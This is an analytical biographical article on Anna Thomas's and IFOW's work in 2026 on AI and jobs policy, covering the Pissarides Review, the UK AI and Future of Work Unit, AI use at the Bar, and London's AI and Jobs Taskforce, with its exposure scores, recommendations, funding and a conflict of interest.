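In July 2026 Thomas agreed with Lane-Fox that transparency was only "entry level", and called for a forward-looking law built on sharing information and consulting workers, which the government could introduce in stages. The same day, the government opened a consultation on technology that monitors workers. When an MP asked her which organisations involved their staff well, Thomas cited eight case studies by IFOW and the CIPD, the professional body for human resources. She didn't name an employer and said that none of the eight had done everything systematically, and the MP asked for more detail.

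### The Pissarides Review

The survey Thomas cited was part of the Pissarides Review, IFOW's largest research project, which developed from the programme she and Pissarides had begun to plan in 2018. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, paid for the review, and IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) puts the cost at £1.8 million. The review examined how automation affects people's access to work, working conditions and health, and who gains or loses.

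The researchers worked at three levels, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *The Future of Work and Well-being*. To map technological change across the country, they built the Disruption Index that Climer had announced. They surveyed companies about their reasons for automating, the obstacles and the results. They also studied eight places in England, Wales and Scotland in detail.

Pissarides led the research, with colleagues from Imperial College London, University College London and Warwick Business School. The foundation lists Thomas second in the team, and IFOW started and hosted the project. But Gilbert was the programme director, so Thomas probably did more to set up the Review and present its findings to politicians than to produce its statistics.

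The company survey, led by James Hayton of Warwick, found that 79% of firms were using automation technologies, including AI, by March 2023. The category is broad, so the figure does not show how many British companies were using AI. Job creation and job quality were better in regions that were more ready for new technology, where readiness included investment in education as well as infrastructure.

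Thomas told MPs in 2022 that the Review had also found that AI funding rounds had grown from £2.5 million to £12.6 million since 2019, presumably on average. That growth shows what investors expected, but she said the effect on work would depend on how companies used the technology. In 2026 she highlighted a management finding from the survey, which she recalled as covering about 2,000 firms. Companies that gave employees a real say tended to get better results from new technology, but few did so.

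### A government unit on the future of work

The Review's final report, in January 2025, also recommended a Future of Work Unit at the centre of government and a dedicated minister. Thomas had wanted something similar for years. The Commission she worked for had proposed a Futures Unit in 2017, and the recalled Commission asked for a national council in 2020. In her Guardian article, she complained that Britain still had no council, strategy or minister to coordinate policy on the future of work.

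On 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit. Civil Service World's *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* reported that it would lead a cross-government programme to prepare for changes in the labour market. The same day, IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026) described such a unit as "a key recommendation" of the Review and said that Gilbert would sit on its expert panel. IFOW later said that officials had invited it to co-host expert roundtables as the work developed.

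According to the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, existing evidence could not answer many of the most important policy questions, and the government created the unit partly to fill that gap. *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), a government paper from that June about the body that absorbed the unit, mentions neither the Review nor IFOW. That is only weak evidence against IFOW's influence, because governments rarely credit think tanks. IFOW certainly asked for a unit first, and if Gilbert joined the panel, officials valued IFOW's expertise. But by 2026 many people were worried about AI and jobs, and ministers might well have set up a unit without the Review.

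The unit did not last long as a separate body. The June paper merged it, with its existing work, into the AI Economics Institute, a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A month later, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would break up DSIT, but the Economics Institute survived. That November, the minister Andrew Western said in a written parliamentary answer that it had received £23 million in the 2026 Budget.

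The Review recommended one unit to both improve the evidence and coordinate policy on innovation, jobs, skills and health. The Economics Institute does the first, but it "is not a policy-setting body". Coordination is instead the job of ministers, including a Minister for AI, who leads a new taskforce, and Kate Dearden, the Minister for the Future of Work. In its *July Newsletter* (2026), which Thomas signed with her team, IFOW said it had argued for Dearden's post since it was founded.

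### AI at the Bar

In 2026 Thomas also wrote about her old profession, in her article for the Bar Council. According to IFOW's research, AI use among lawyers is very uneven. Some use bought-in tools for research and document review, while others have built AI into central parts of the business, such as setting prices. Thomas cites a LexisNexis survey in which 43% of barristers said they used AI for legal work. LexisNexis has an interest in the subject because it sells AI tools to lawyers. The figure also counts both people who use AI once a month and people who use it all day.

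IFOW also found widespread concern about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that people use outside any formal rules. For example, a barrister might paste a client's confidential papers into a chatbot on her own phone without her chambers ever knowing. The article doesn't say how often this happens, and it would be hard to measure because people may not admit to it in a survey.

She argues that lawyers, not technology companies, should decide where lawyers use AI, because lawyers remain responsible for the results. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a lawyer put invented cases before the court, and the judges warned that misuse of AI had serious implications for justice. Barristers who rely on invented cases can face disciplinary action, whichever program produced them. Thomas therefore wants chambers and firms to adopt clear AI policies, pay for training, let colleagues learn from each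 other, and plan which tasks to automate and which skills to protect.

This remedy is gentler than the one she proposes for other workplaces, where she wants the law to make employers act. The difference is partly justified, because barristers already answer to a regulator and to the courts. Most are also self-employed, so there is often no employer to carry out an impact assessment. But chambers also have clerks, other staff and trainees, who have much less say over which software they use. A policy written by senior barristers could protect barristers' judgement and still leave the clerks with worse jobs. The article ends by inviting lawyers to complete an IFOW survey, supported by the Bar Council, about their experience of AI at work.

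## Deputy chair of London's AI and Jobs Taskforce, 2026

In April 2026 Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, made Thomas deputy chair of a new taskforce on AI and jobs in the capital. He had announced it in a January speech at Mansion House, where he warned that AI could bring mass unemployment if governments, businesses and regulators were slow to control it, according to TechRepublic's *Mayor Pushes AI skills Drive to Protect London Jobs* (2026). He expected the effect on London's jobs market to be "seismic", as Computer Weekly's *Mayor of London Sadiq Khan calls for urgent action* reported, partly because finance and the creative industries were among the sectors AI was most likely to change.

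The taskforce had about three months to find out how AI was already changing work in London, who was losing out, and what City Hall could do about skills and routes into work. It could only advise. Martha Lane-Fox chaired it. The Mayor of London's *Mayor announces tech pioneer Baroness Lane-Fox as Chair* (2026) names six other members besides Thomas:

- Adam Cantwell-Corn, who leads on AI policy at the TUC
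- Sara Gorton, London regional secretary of the union UNISON
- Angie Ma, co-founder of the AI company Faculty
- John Amaechi, an organisational psychologist
- Caroline Al-Beyerty, chief financial officer of the City of London Corporation, which governs the financial district
- Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI

None came from an organisation for small businesses or freelancers, though the taskforce later found that many small firms were falling behind and some creative freelancers were losing work. When she was appointed, Thomas called the subject "the most important economic and social challenge of our era" and said London could improve working lives and productivity together.

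### Scoring exposure

The taskforce started from a working paper by GLA Economics, the research unit of the Greater London Authority (GLA), which the mayor heads. The paper, *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026), measured exposure, meaning how far AI could perform or change an occupation's tasks. It applied estimates from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, to London's mix of jobs.

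The ILO scores individual tasks on how far generative AI could do them, then classes each occupation by its average score and how much its scores vary. Nearly everything a data-entry clerk does scores highly, so the occupation goes into the top class. A solicitor's drafting may score just as highly, but negotiating with the other side scores much lower.

On this measure, at least 46% of London's workers, about 2.4 million people, were in exposed occupations, against 38% across the UK. Just over 300,000 were in the top class, mostly in routine administration. The 46% is easy to overstate. In April, Dwan-O'Reilly wrote that AI could automate "a share" of these workers' tasks, and by July GLA Economics called it "a significant share". But the scores reflect what AI models could do in early 2025, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

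### Scoring adaptive capacity

Exposure alone does not show who would cope if their work changed. IFOW therefore scored occupations on adaptive capacity as well, meaning how well workers in an occupation are placed to adjust if AI changes or removes their tasks. According to GLA Economics' *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor's AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026), the score has four parts:

- a financial buffer, which gives people time to retrain or look for work
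- skills that they could use in other occupations
- the availability of other jobs in the local labour market
- the age profile of the workforce, which matters because older people often find it harder to change occupation

Two groups in the legal and financial sector show how the scores combine. Established professionals, such as an experienced solicitor, have high exposure because much of their work is drafting and analysis. But the solicitor probably has savings and could move to a company's legal department or a regulator. A back-office administrator at the same firm also has high exposure, but earns less and has fewer jobs to move to. GLA Economics describes the first group as generally well placed and the second as short of both resources and alternatives. It doesn't publish scores for individual occupations, so these details are only illustrative.

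IFOW found that just over half of London's employment was in occupations like the solicitor's, with relatively high exposure and above-average capacity to adapt. About 600,000 people worked in occupations like the administrator's, with higher exposure and lower capacity. Most of these jobs were clerical or administrative and tended to pay less than the London median. Women held two-thirds of them, according to IFOW's July newsletter.

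These results do not quite match the 46%. The 600,000 are about 12% of London's workers, and adding them to "just over half" gives more than 60% with relatively high exposure, so IFOW must have used a lower threshold than the ILO's or a different measure. In July, Thomas said that 600,000 Londoners were in jobs "highly exposed to AI but least equipped to adapt". This is stronger than the finding, which was only that their exposure was higher and their capacity lower.

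The method has other limits. It gives each occupation a single score, so a newly qualified solicitor and a senior partner may look the same, even though IFOW's own work on law firms found junior roles more vulnerable. It also compares occupations with each other, so workers in an occupation that scores above average may still lack the savings to survive six months without pay.

The availability of other jobs is a particular problem. An administrator might be able to move into bookkeeping or reception work today, but if AI reduces demand for all three at once, those alternatives disappear just when she needs them. The same could happen to solicitors hoping to move into compliance. GLA Economics mentions no adjustment for this. It stresses that the score identifies people who may need support and doesn't predict that they will lose their jobs.

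### Entry-level work

IFOW also surveyed employers, interviewed companies and experts, and analysed job advertisements, freelance platforms and 8,700 company reports. Of those reports, 17% discussed adopting AI, and far fewer discussed governing it. About 40% of surveyed employers said output had risen, a similar share said it had not changed, and about a fifth said it had fallen.

The evidence on young workers was mixed. At the GLA's meetings with businesses and other organisations, people described a "hidden labour market contraction", in which employers stop recruiting instead of making anyone redundant. But IFOW's survey found entry-level hiring broadly stable and no clear link between adopting AI and recruiting fewer juniors. Employers that had changed entry-level roles had more often created new ones than removed them.

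Thomas nevertheless said in July that "the first rung of the career ladder is narrowing". Her evidence for this was stronger on progression than on hiring. Junior lawyers learn by drafting and reviewing documents, and in studies of specific legal tasks, advanced AI models raised productivity by 50% to 130%. A law firm could keep hiring the same number of trainees but give them much less of this practice. IFOW found that the routes from junior and support jobs into established professional work appeared to be narrowing in all three sectors it studied.

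IFOW was more cautious about AI's effect on hiring in November, when its associate director Oliver Nash gave evidence to the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor. Jaffer (2026), in *Young Londoners 'highly exposed' to risk of AI taking jobs*, reports Nash's view that AI was probably one cause of falling vacancies, but that how much it contributed was uncertain because employers also faced changes to National Insurance and high energy costs. At the same hearing, Lizzie Crowley of the CIPD cited a survey in which 40% of employers expected to cut early-career recruitment over the next three years and 27% expected to increase it, though many of the employers were still experimenting.

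### Driverless taxis

Assembly member Elly Baker had asked Khan to widen the remit soon after he announced the taskforce. According to Highways News' *Robotaxis*, she argued that AI was only one of the technologies affecting jobs, and that driverless vehicles threatened more than 100,000 taxi and private hire workers. She wanted Khan either to have the taskforce examine automation in general or to set up a parallel group to assess the risks and plan how to protect workers.

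Her criticism applies to the 46% figure. It measures what generative AI can do, so a taxi driver scores low no matter how good driverless cars become.

Khan does not appear to have replied publicly, but the taskforce took up the subject. It chose transport and autonomous systems as one of three sectors for IFOW to study, alongside the creative industries and financial, professional and legal services. The GLA also consulted Uber, the driverless technology company Wayve, and several unions.

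IFOW expected automation in transport to come in three stages. Automated systems would first assist and supervise workers while collecting data, then operate with workers still present, and finally replace some of them. IFOW found transport among the most vulnerable sectors it studied, because transport workers had fewer transferable skills and alternative jobs, and many were migrants or self-employed. Baker therefore got much of the analysis she wanted, but none of the three main recommendations is a plan for drivers.

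In November, Wright (2026) reported in *Can London get the best of AI while coping with its danger* that Waymo and its rivals were competing to be first onto London's streets. Transport for London could still refuse them and was about to issue guidance.

### The recommendations and the £30 million

Khan accepted the recommendations on 21 July 2026. The first of the main ones was an Early Action System, which would combine labour market data with information from employers and local areas to spot changes before they became a crisis. Londoners at a GLA workshop liked the idea, provided the results were public and covered people official data often misses, such as carers and the self-employed.

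The second was an AI at Work Partnership, in which employers, workers, unions and educators would redesign jobs together. Employers would make commitments, including one to involve staff in significant uses of AI. These commitments are weaker than the consultation law Thomas asked MPs for that same month, but London's mayor has no power over employment law. Amaechi praised the plan in *The Performance Case for Being Human* but acknowledged a similar limit, that executives still make the decisions even when policy changes the incentives.

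The third was a Future Ready Guarantee, under which young people would work with employers on real business problems and gain a recognised way to demonstrate skills such as judgement and communication. The name is rather misleading, since the published description includes no guarantee of a job.

Thomas welcomed the report and said Khan was right to want "AI realism", not just AI skills. In April, Khan had used "realism" to mean an approach that recognised both the dangers and the possibilities. In July he criticised both people who predicted mass unemployment and those who thought AI would solve everything. He had raised the prospect of mass unemployment himself in January, though only as a result of failing to act.

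Thomas also said that the research mapped routes from at-risk jobs into good work. IFOW had sorted roles partly by where they lead. Its categories included "gateway" roles, which open up many careers, and "transition" roles, whose skills transfer to related occupations. GLA Economics' summary explains these categories but doesn't set out a route for, say, a payroll clerk. It reports that demand had shifted towards care and other people-facing work, but care work in Britain is often badly paid, so moving into it would leave many clerks worse off.

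The £30 million divides as follows, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026):

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Support for about 6,000 young people outside work, education and training, over two years | £10.5 million |
| Careers advice and contact with employers through about 725 schools, colleges and other institutions | £7.3 million |
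| Help for small and medium-sized businesses to use AI | £12 million |

After rounding, the first two add up to the £18 million that Khan announced with the report. Both continue existing programmes, and he had announced the £12 million a month earlier. The money therefore fits the taskforce's aims but is not a budget for its three main proposals. Very little of it is aimed directly at the 600,000 workers in the taskforce's best-known finding, most of whom already have jobs and left school long ago. Khan also promised to expand AI training for Londoners, which could help these workers, but he gave no separate sum for it in the announcement.

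The taskforce also wanted ministers to give London more control over skills funding, test incentives for employers who invest in their workers during the transition, and let the city keep some of the public money saved when people find work. Khan asked to meet the Minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, to discuss this.

By November there was some progress. Natan Doron, Khan's chief adviser on AI, told a conference that City Hall would launch an early warning dashboard in the New Year and was already working on new routes into financial services jobs. He also said the GLA was improving its data and training young people in "human capabilities".

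### IFOW's double position

City Hall funded IFOW to supply research to a taskforce whose deputy chair was IFOW's founding director. IFOW's *Mayor of London accepts all AI and Jobs Taskforce recommendations* discloses both the grant and Thomas's post, and says the grant also paid for developing policy. The Greater London Authority recorded its contribution to the research as a formal decision, DD2806. The arrangement was public but still created a conflict of interest, because Thomas helped to lead the taskforce that directed IFOW's sector studies and then judged what the evidence meant.

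City Hall's July announcement could have made this clearer. It named IFOW as the taskforce's research partner but described Thomas as "Head of Policy for the Future of Work Commission", the job she had held in 2017. This was probably a mistake, but readers would not have learned from the announcement that she directed the institute behind the research. IFOW also blurred the roles. Its *AI and Jobs Taskforce* describes IFOW as an "independent research organisation" that contributed evidence, while the newsletter Thomas signed said Khan had accepted "all of our recommendations".

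The taskforce also had other evidence. The GLA held 21 consultations with 182 people from 144 organisations, and 1,227 Londoners answered an online survey, though the GLA did not weight the answers to match the city's population. BusinessLDN (2026), which represents London employers, contributed findings from its own committee on AI. Its deputy chief executive, Muniya Barua, said in *Mayor right to recognise that London is at sharp end* that the taskforce's focus on skills, better data and working with employers reflected many of the committee's recommendations. This is good evidence that these ideas had support beyond IFOW, although employers also had an interest in the outcome.

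Some of the checks were less independent than they appear. Dwan-O'Reilly thanked IFOW for its guidance on the GLA's working paper. IFOW's sector studies had 34 outside advisers, from universities, the Bank of England and elsewhere. But Gina Neff, who co-chaired the creative industries group, sits on IFOW's board.

The research shows little sign of bias towards alarming results. It found that junior hiring was stable and that most exposed Londoners were well placed to adapt, which are unlikely findings for a think tank trying to justify an intervention. The conflict of interest matters more for the choice of remedies. IFOW had long argued for involving workers and tracking disruption early, and the taskforce recommended both. An Early Action System will also need researchers, and IFOW would be an obvious candidate, though there is no sign that City Hall has promised it any work.

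Neither City Hall nor IFOW said in its announcements whether Thomas recused herself from decisions about the grant or from judging her institute's findings. In July, GLA Economics described IFOW's full research as forthcoming. Other researchers will need the occupation scores and thresholds to check the 600,000 figure.
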